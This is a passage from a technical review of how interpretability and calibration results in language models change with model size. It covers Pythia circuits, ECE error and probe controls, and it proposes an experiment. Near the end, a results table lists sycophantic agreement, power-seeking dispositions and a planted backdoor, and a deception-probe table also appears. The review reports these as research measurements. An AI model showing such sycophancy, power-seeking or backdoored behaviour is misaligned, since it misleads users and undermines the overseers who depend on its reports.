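| Pythia-410M | 384 | 80,581 | 4.3% | about 3,500 |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 10,009 | 9.4% | about 940 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 80,581 | 2.6% | about 2,100 |

The circuit in Pythia-410M has nearly four times as many connections as the one in Pythia-1B. Circuit size seems to follow the number of heads more closely than the number of parameters. The comparison is rough because the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each model, and the circuits in the two largest models reproduced the full model's output less accurately.

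They extracted 75 circuits, varying how common the copied words were, and got a different set of connections each time, even when they repeated the search with equally common words. Their main finding is that the circuits were interchangeable despite these differences. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

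Two models can have different-looking circuits and still solve a task in the same way, so testing what the components do is a better way to compare sizes than comparing circuit diagrams. Pythia-70M was an exception on several measures, but it completed only 30% to 67% of the sequences correctly, so its results may reflect partial learning of the task more than a general property of small models.

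An effect can have the same sign at every model size but vary a lot in strength. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which Pythia models wrongly prefer a repeated word. Replacing the output of the first feed-forward block with its output for text without the repetition reduced the error at all five sizes tested. The improvement, measured in logits, fell from 1.81 at 70 million parameters to 0.77 at 160 million and 0.15 at 410 million, but was larger again at 1 billion (0.49) and 1.4 billion (0.37).

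### A circuit that small models lack

Some circuits exist only in models so large that experiments on them take a lot of compute. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, turns its choice of answer into the letter A, B, C or D. Chinchilla scored 68% on MMLU, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about what guessing would give. The 7-billion-parameter version did a little better (32%) when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, so part of its difficulty was matching an answer to its letter.

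The methods developed on small models also worked on a larger model. Of about 5,200 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the total direct boost to the correct letter. When the researchers copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's correct letter. Some of the heads attended from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copied it.

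The researchers had found the right heads but could only partly explain what they represent. A simplified version of the heads that compared letters along only three dimensions performed as well as the original, and those dimensions seemed to encode an item's place in a list. But the labels themselves also mattered, which position alone wouldn't explain. With random letters in place of A to D, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

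In a result relevant to confidence, the two components with the largest direct effect on the correct letter had a much smaller effect once later layers' responses were included. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that those layers may weaken logits that are too strong, which is also what entropy neurons do, but they didn't test this.

Chinchilla's smaller versions may lack the circuit because they had too little training on multiple-choice questions. Lieberum and colleagues think such questions are rare in the training text, not inherently hard for a network to learn. A small model trained on many of them might therefore develop a similar circuit.

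### Attention type or size

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of a model's attention affects its circuits more than the model's size does. In standard attention, every head computes its own keys, which determine where it attends, and its own values, which determine what it copies. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove, starting with the most important, before performance fell by 80%.

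| Model | Name task | Induction | Facts the whole family knows | Facts this model knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The families clearly differ, and within Pythia there is no consistent trend with size. That is good evidence that circuits don't always spread out as models grow.

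The comparison between Pythia and Qwen is much weaker evidence about attention. All the Pythia models use one type of attention and all the Qwen models use the other, so the six models amount to only two cases. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The prompts differed too in the test of factual knowledge, where Pythia completed sentences and Qwen answered questions. Any of these differences could have produced the gap.

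The counts may not be comparable either. Six or seven heads share each set of keys and values in these Qwen models. According to Venkatesh, ablating one shared set disrupts every head that uses it. If each ablation did this, a fair comparison would ablate Pythia's heads six or seven at a time. The 22 heads of Pythia-1.4B's induction circuit would then make at least four groups, compared with six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

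It is also somewhat unclear what the ablations damaged. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer for both the name task and factual recall. Removing part of the first layer might disrupt the processing of any text. Venkatesh's controls don't rule this out because they ablated heads in other layers. Measuring ordinary next-token loss after the same ablation would help test for this.

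Venkatesh also reports an abrupt change with size within Qwen2.5. Ablating all the attention in the first layer reduced factual accuracy by 36% in the smallest model, but by 97% and 93% in the two larger models. How much the circuit changes is less certain, because the paper gives the smallest model's ablation count as one in one place and eight in another.

Results for Pythia-160M depend heavily on the choice of test. Venkatesh used sequences that repeated only one token before the one to predict, and found no working induction circuit in the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues used sequences that repeated five, and found that the model copied almost perfectly.

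Other work gives mixed hints about how spread out induction circuits are. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found 11 induction heads in Pythia-410M and 6 stronger ones in a 124-million-parameter model from another family, so the larger model had the more spread-out circuit in that comparison. In *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), a model that computes its keys and values from one compressed vector had all five of its induction heads in a single layer. Neither study compared models that differed in only one respect.

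#### Findings that cross families and findings that don't

Some functions appear in several model families. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or one number into the next, in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models from 31 million to at least 12 billion parameters. Across these models, the heads behaved alike and also used similar internal features for numbers. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports a more limited match between two code models, which formed circuits for the same concepts but in different layers.

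Other findings hold across sizes within one model family but fail outside it. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, moved activation vectors a fixed distance, either by rotating them or by changing their length. In Pythia-410M, rotating them raised the language-modelling loss 23 times as much as changing their length. In Pythia-1.4B, the ratio was 57. But in TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, changing the length did about five times more damage than rotation.

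Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation explains the reversal, since TinyLlama uses a version that doesn't subtract the mean. If so, results about entropy neurons, which also act through normalisation, may need checking in models that use each type.

Even the growth within Pythia is uncertain. The researchers used the same absolute distance in both models, and the ratio was higher for smaller movements. If activation vectors are longer in Pythia-1.4B, the same distance is a smaller relative change, which alone would raise the ratio.

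### A size trend that changes direction

A trend can also reverse within a single model family if the test changes. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how much a word's logit rises because the word has just appeared in the prompt, a tendency called contextual entrainment. They put a short text before a factual question, such as one about the capital of Germany, and fitted the rise to $a N^b$, where N is the number of parameters. A negative b means larger models are less affected.

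| Text before the question | b in Cerebras-GPT (111M–13B) | b in Pythia (410M–12B) |
|---|---|---|
| A false answer to the question | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| A related true statement | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| An unrelated true statement | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| A random word | +0.22 | +0.16 |

A false answer had a smaller effect on the largest Cerebras-GPT model than on the smallest (2.30 logits, down from 9.69), but a random word had a larger one (1.97 logits, up from 0.82). Whether larger models are more easily distracted therefore depends on the type of distraction. This pattern appeared in two model families, which makes it one of the better-supported size trends in this area.

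Kukreja and colleagues propose that larger models are better both at copying from the prompt and at filtering out what conflicts with stored knowledge. They measured only outputs, so they can't tell whether the two abilities have separate circuits. Larger models may simply have stored the capital of Germany more reliably, making a false statement in the prompt less likely to change their answer. A model of a few million parameters probably hasn't stored this fact at all, so the false-answer test would mostly measure copying.

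### Feature interference in small and large models

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal in the Noise* that some overlaps between features in small models recur in larger ones, which suggests that these overlaps are not just accidents of a small model's training. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, to find pairs of features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small that seemed unrelated in meaning but had overlapping directions. They then tested whether text linked to one feature of a pair made larger models more likely to produce words linked to the other.

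The chosen text often had a higher success rate than random text in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and in Gemma 2 9B, but the effect was small. For places, numbers and science, the difference was usually less than four percentage points, and several other kinds of feature showed no clear transfer. The effect was unreliable even in the two models that supplied the pairs. For science words in Pythia-70M, the chosen text did worse than random text.

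Some of the transfer may also come from topics that often occur together in writing, since any model trained on ordinary text could link them, whatever its capacity. Language models acting as judges found a plausible connection in about 28% of the supposedly unrelated pairs. Gong and colleagues used the pairs to influence the larger models but did not measure whether the same directions overlap inside them. Their results therefore show that the models share some associations, but not that interference in small models carries over to large ones.

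## How to design a comparison that isolates model size

Several reported size trends may come from differences in attention type, training data or scoring. Even the models in Pythia, probably the best-controlled public family, differ in more than size. The table lists the main differences that can be mistaken for a size effect.

| Difference between models | What it can imitate | Check |
|---|---|---|
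| Accuracy near chance | Good calibration or poor discrimination in small models | Use questions that every size answers better than chance |
| Training tokens per parameter | Overconfidence in large models that repeat their data | Vary size and tokens separately |
| Learning rate | Better or worse results at one size | Choose it by the same search at every size |
| Numerical precision | A failure that looks like a capacity limit | Use one number format throughout |
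| Share of weights in the embedding tables | A steeper or flatter trend | Report both parameter counts |
| Depth or attention type | A change in how a mechanism works | Change only the width |
| Instruction tuning | Overconfidence at some sizes | Use base models, or one tuning recipe for all |
| Width of a probe's input | More internal information in large models | Limit the input and probe untrained copies |

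### What else changes with size in Pythia

The standard tests are often too hard for small models. Biderman and colleagues report ARC-Challenge accuracies of 18% at 70 million parameters, 24% at 1 billion and 32% at 12 billion. Guessing would give about 25%. On WSC, a two-option test of what a pronoun refers to, five of the eight models score 36.5%, probably because they favour the same options. The 410-million-parameter model scores 56.7%, so a researcher who compared it only with the 160-million-parameter model could mistake a change in guessing habits for an effect of size.

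Easier tests avoid this problem. Accuracy rises from 37% for the smallest of the eight models to 70% for the largest on ARC-Easy, and from 60% to 90% on SciQ, another set of science questions. Van der Wal and colleagues found that even Pythia-14M beats chance on both. Tests can also be too easy. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), one model answered all 108 questions correctly, so it had no AUROC, which requires at least one wrong answer.

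The amount of training text per parameter is harder to control. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) trained models of eight sizes on repeated passes over the same billion tokens. Loss on new text was lowest after 15.3 passes for the 127-million-parameter model and after 3.6 for the 2-billion-parameter model, and then rose. The three smallest models, of 14 to 59 million parameters, showed no clear rise even after 64 passes. After ten passes, the largest models would therefore be overfitting and probably overconfident, while the smallest would not.

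It is better to vary model size and the number of training tokens separately than to give every model the same number of tokens per parameter, because with a fixed ratio larger models see more text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compared such designs with ones that use a few fixed ratios. In its 16-bit training runs, varying the two separately gave better predictions in 296 of 300 comparisons.

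Pythia's peak learning rate drops from 0.001 to 0.0006 between 70 and 160 million parameters, so a difference between those two models could come partly from the learning rate. The learning rate schedule also depends on the version of the training code. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), one version reaches its lowest learning rate around step 115,000 of 143,000, while a newer version reaches it only at the end. Anyone training an extra size to add to the family should use the version that trained the existing models.

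#### The 1B model and faulty checkpoints

Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) left Pythia-1B out of the size comparison in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* for three reasons. EleutherAI trained it in bfloat16, a different 16-bit format from the one it used for the other models. It also has fewer layers than the next smaller and next larger models, and its checkpoint at step 116,000 is faulty.

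The faulty checkpoint doesn't affect a comparison of fully trained models, but the other two reasons do. Precision could matter particularly for confidence, since a probability that rounded to zero seems to have made the smallest models collapse in the "I don't know" experiment. Reporting results with and without the 1B model would be sensible.

*Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) found a different fault in Pythia-2.8B, whose checkpoints for steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 load identical weights. A researcher who used them to study how calibration develops would find no change. Comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the files' contents, reveals such duplicates.

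Within Pythia, comparing the 14-, 31- and 70-million-parameter models isolates size best, because they have the same depth and peak learning rate. But the attention heads in Pythia-70M are still twice as wide as those in Pythia-14M.

### Sampling error in ECE

ECE averages absolute gaps, so random errors can't cancel out, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive score. Suppose such a model answers 1,000 questions, sorted into ten bins of 100, and has a 50% chance of being right on each. The accuracy in one bin then has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. The average absolute error of a normal variable is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the expected ECE is 0.04. For N answers in B equal bins with accuracies $a_b$, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is

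$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi N}}\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \sqrt{a_b(1-a_b)}.$$

The measured ECE also varies between test sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 in this example. Two perfectly calibrated models tested on separate sets of this kind would differ in ECE by 0.02 or more about one time in seven. With 10,000 questions, the expected ECE falls to 0.013.

This error can create a false size effect. By the same formula, a perfectly calibrated model that is right only 5% of the time has an expected ECE of 0.017 on the same 1,000 questions. It would appear about 0.02 better calibrated than the first model, on average, only because it is less accurate.

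Results from real models are similarly uncertain. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), one model had an ECE of 0.097 on 1,000 MMLU questions, with a 95% interval from 0.075 to 0.126. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on random subsets of 771 questions. The standard deviation of its ECE was 0.038 with 50 questions and 0.008 with 500. The 0.008 underestimates how much ECE would vary across new sets of 500 questions, because subsets of 500 drawn from 771 overlap heavily. Correcting for the overlap gives about 0.013.

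#### Corrections

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated models whose true calibration error they knew and measured how far different estimates were from it. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave less bias than bins of equal width. They recommend combining such bins with one of two methods:

- The debiased estimator works out how much of each bin's gap is likely to come from chance and subtracts it.
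- ECE-sweep starts with one bin and keeps increasing the number until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next.

In realistic simulations based on image classifiers, ECE-sweep had about 30% less bias than the debiased estimator, but the debiased estimator did better when the model was perfectly calibrated. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for language models.

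For very small models, the debiased estimator is probably safer than ECE-sweep. If a model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, then with two bins, the higher-confidence bin will have the lower accuracy about half the time. ECE-sweep then stops at one bin, where overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out.

Neither method lets a small test detect small calibration errors. In another simulation by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting an error of 2% required more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% showed up reliably. They measured error as the root mean square gap, so these thresholds don't apply exactly to ordinary ECE.

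A paired bootstrap is the natural test of the difference in scores between two models that answer the same questions. It draws questions at random with replacement, recomputes both models' scores on them, and repeats this many times. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) used it to compare two confidence measures in 15 combinations of model and test. The difference in ECE was statistically significant in 11, and the other four had only 466 questions each. The bootstrap estimates random variation but doesn't remove bias, so it should use a debiased score.

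Pairing also requires a score for every question from every model. Ghosh and colleagues had 2,451 results for agreement among samples but only 1,166 for stated confidence, so they compared signals on the 842 questions that had results for every signal. Comparisons of size also need a shared set of questions, since small models may more often give answers that the scoring software can't read.

### Controls for probes

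A probe can learn a task by itself, even if the language model's activations contain little relevant information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

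A linear probe trained to identify parts of speech from ELMo, an early pretrained text encoder, had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units had almost the same real accuracy, 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points and its result is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Weight decay and smaller training sets could also help, but dropout and early stopping were unreliable.

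For a confidence probe, a suitable control would shuffle the "right" and "wrong" labels among questions of the same topic and length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control. Its probes predicted whether an internal state copied from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could have done well from position alone. When the labels were shuffled within each position, the probes' AUROC fell on average by 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes had detected more than position.

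Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that the activations may contain what a probe needs for the control task, such as the identity of the word. If word identity is easier to read in larger models, selectivity could fall with size even though the information of interest hasn't changed. Researchers should therefore report the accuracy on each task as well as the difference.

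#### Probes with more inputs

Larger models also give a probe more numbers to work with. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can read almost any smooth property from enough random features. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, a probe recovered both almost perfectly from an *untrained* network about 100 units wide. A model's errors are presumably harder to predict than two simple quantities, so extra width could keep improving the probe well beyond 100 units.

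*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that linear probes for emotion are more accurate in models wider than about 2,000 dimensions than in narrower ones. The wider models may represent emotion better, or the probes may be more accurate only because they have more inputs.

Probing an untrained copy of each model would help separate these explanations. Van der Wal and colleagues did this for seven language tasks in Pythia models from 14 to 410 million parameters. They measured how compactly a probe could encode the right labels, relative to a probe on the untrained model. Results on grammar tasks were similar at all sizes. On tasks about meaning, such as sentiment, models above 100 million parameters did better than smaller ones by 5 to 10 percentage points, so this gain is unlikely to come from width alone.

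Another check is to reduce every model's activations to the same number of principal components, the directions along which they vary most. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) did this with deception probes.

| Model size | AUROC, 1 component | AUROC, 5 components | AUROC, 50 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.609 | 0.908 | 0.999 |
| 4B | 0.661 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| 12B | 0.804 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
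| 27B | 0.672 | 0.990 | 0.999 |

Model size makes no difference with 50 components. With five, the smallest model does worst, but scores don't improve steadily with size. Because the conclusion depends on the number of components, results for several numbers are worth reporting. A poor score also doesn't prove that a confidence signal is missing, because a signal that varies little compared with other features could fall outside the leading components.

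### Matching models by loss

Larger models usually predict text better, and this alone may explain a difference in confidence. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) gives perplexities on Wikipedia text of 169 for Pythia-14M, 114 for Pythia-31M and 94 for Pythia-70M. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) cites evidence that many abilities appear once a model's loss falls below a certain level, regardless of the model's size.

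Researchers should compare models both after training on the same text and at the same loss. If two sizes differ after training on the same text but not at the same loss, the difference probably reflects general skill at predicting text. If they still differ at the same loss, size probably matters in some other way.

Pythia's saved checkpoints let researchers match models of different sizes on loss, since an early checkpoint of the 70-million-parameter model can have the same loss as the finished 14-million-parameter model. But the early checkpoint has seen much less text, and its learning rate is still high. Shorter training runs that each complete their own learning-rate schedule avoid the learning-rate problem. A small model's last checkpoint also may not be its best. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million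 parameters, with the largest drops in the smallest models.

Matching models by loss works best when they were trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that changing the pretraining data substantially altered how loss on one text related to loss on another, while changing the architecture or tokenizer had little effect. When tokenizers differ, losses should be compared in bits per byte.

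### Training several models of each size

Two training runs of the same size can differ a lot. Van der Wal and colleagues found moderate agreement between runs on individual answers, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement. Two of their ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers with sudden jumps in loss. Researchers with only one run per size could have used one of these outliers without knowing it.

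Calibration varies between runs too. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a classifier had an ECE of 9.6% when trained on a tenth of the examples and 4.1% when trained on a fifth, but differences between amounts of data were about as large as those between random seeds.

If a result has a standard deviation of s across seeds, the 95% interval for its mean extends about 2.5s on either side of the mean with three seeds, 1.2s with five and 0.7s with ten. Going from three seeds to five halves the interval's width.

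### Deciding in advance what would count

With several sizes, measures and seeds, a researcher can nearly always find some trend after seeing the results. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, guarded against this by publishing the analysis and decision rule before looking at the results. Canale measured the training compute needed to bring an unwanted behaviour below a set rate. If that compute grows as $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the parameter count, an exponent below 1 means the compute grows more slowly than the model.

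The rule used a margin of 0.1 on either side of an exponent of 1. Canale would conclude that "scaling helps" only if the whole interval for the exponent lay below 0.9, and that cost grows faster than model size only if the whole interval lay above 1.1. An interval entirely between these limits would mean that cost grows roughly in proportion to size. Any other result would be undetermined.

| Behaviour | Models | Exponent | Interval | Verdict |
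|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam classifier fooled by attacks | Pythia, 14M–2.8B | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| False answers | Qwen2.5, 0.5B–72B | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as power-seeking | Qwen2.5, 0.5B–72B | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | Qwen2.5, 0.5B–72B | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
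| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 0.5B–14B | – | – | Undetermined |

The Pythia result comes from existing data in which the smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five. Among the four smallest models, which all trained for 60 rounds, the exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to show whether the measured quantity rises or falls with size. Counting only non-embedding parameters lowered the exponent fitted to all eight sizes from 0.60 to 0.45, so the result also depends on how size is measured.

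In the only registered run at 72 billion parameters, the model took far longer than expected to stop agreeing with users, which suggested that the amount of training needed rises sharply at the largest size. Two more runs with different seeds reached the target after only 128 to 256 examples. With these runs included, the exponent fell to 0.83, and the result remained undetermined.

A verdict reached by a fixed rule can still depend on the target and on which models are included. Larger models started with fewer false answers, so they had less to correct. When Canale changed the target to half of each model's starting rate, the exponent for false answers rose from 0.09, on a comparable reading of the original target, to 0.57, and the verdict became undetermined. Both "scaling helps" verdicts for Qwen2.5 held in a registered replication on Qwen3, but the verdict for risky dispositions depended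 on the smallest Qwen3 model. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20.

The fitted exponents also rose when the Qwen2.5 models below 3 billion parameters were left out, from −0.05 to 0.18 for false answers and from 0.48 to 0.71 for dispositions. A single trend fitted to all sizes may therefore describe neither the smallest nor the largest models well.

### A proposed design for a confidence head

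The proposed design below combines these methods. It would test whether a confidence head works in small models, and whether training it jointly with the language model harms small models more than large ones.

Every model has eight layers, attention heads of width 32 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, with separate input and output tables. Only the model width and the number of attention heads change.

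| Width | Non-embedding parameters | Share in the two tables | Tokens per non-embedding parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.89 million | 47% | 8,900 |
| 224 | 4.8 million | 27% | 1,700 |
| 448 | 19.3 million | 16% | 410 |
| 1,024 | 101 million | 8% | 79 |
| 2,048 | 403 million | 4% | 20 |

Keeping depth fixed makes the largest model unusually shallow, so the results would be about width. An additional model with 16 layers of width 320 would show whether depth matters, since it has 19.7 million non-embedding parameters, close to the middle size.

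**Data.** Every model is trained once on the main training set, which is 8 billion tokens of newly generated text. Most of it is simple stories, which a model of this size can learn, and a tenth is sequences from hidden Markov models, for which the correct probabilities are known. A pilot should confirm that the smallest model clearly beats chance on both. Further runs with 0.5 and 2 billion tokens, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, would make it possible to match models of different sizes by loss.

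One version of each model trains on text alone. A linear head then learns to predict, from the model's frozen last-layer activations, whether the model's top next-token prediction is right. A second version trains with the same head from the start, with a weight of 0.1 on the confidence loss. Both versions use the same starting weights, data order, number format and learning rate. A search on the text-only model would set the learning rate separately for each size. The output probabilities and the head's loss use 32-bit numbers. A third version trains with shuffled confidence labels, to show how much harm comes from adding any second loss.

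The test uses 50,000 predictions, each from a different story, and reports separate results for words that depend on earlier events. It records language-modelling loss, AUROC and debiased ECE with equal-sized bins. It also records the Brier score divided by its uncertainty component, so that models of different accuracy can be compared. The probability of the top token is the baseline for the head. Probes on untrained copies of the models and on a fixed number of principal components check for the effect of width.

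The main comparison uses five seeds at each size. The main result is the joint head's AUROC minus the frozen head's, with a 95% interval across seeds. If the largest model shows a gain of more than 0.01, the gain counts as persisting at a smaller size when the whole interval for that size is above 0.01, as absent when the interval lies between −0.01 and 0.01, and as reversed when the interval is below −0.01. Any other result is undetermined and requires five more seeds. A similar rule applies to the language-modelling loss, with a margin of 0.5%.

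| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Joint training raises language-modelling loss more in narrow models, without a larger gain in the head | The objectives compete more in small models |
| The rise in loss exceeds the weighted gain in confidence loss | Training has gone wrong, so check the learning rate and precision before blaming capacity |
| Shuffled labels raise the loss just as much | The harm comes from adding a loss, whatever it teaches |
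| The joint head is better at every size and language-modelling loss hardly changes | Joint training is worthwhile even in small models |
| The joint and frozen heads are equally good | A frozen head is enough |
| Neither head beats the top token's probability | The head adds nothing useful |
| Sizes differ after equal text but not at equal loss | The difference follows general skill at predicting text |
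| Probes improve with width equally in trained and untrained models | The trend comes from the probe's input |
| ECE changes with size but AUROC doesn't | Larger and smaller models differ mainly in their level of confidence |

One main run of the largest model would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, or roughly half a day on a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. The three smallest sizes together need about 6% as much computation, so it makes sense to run them first.
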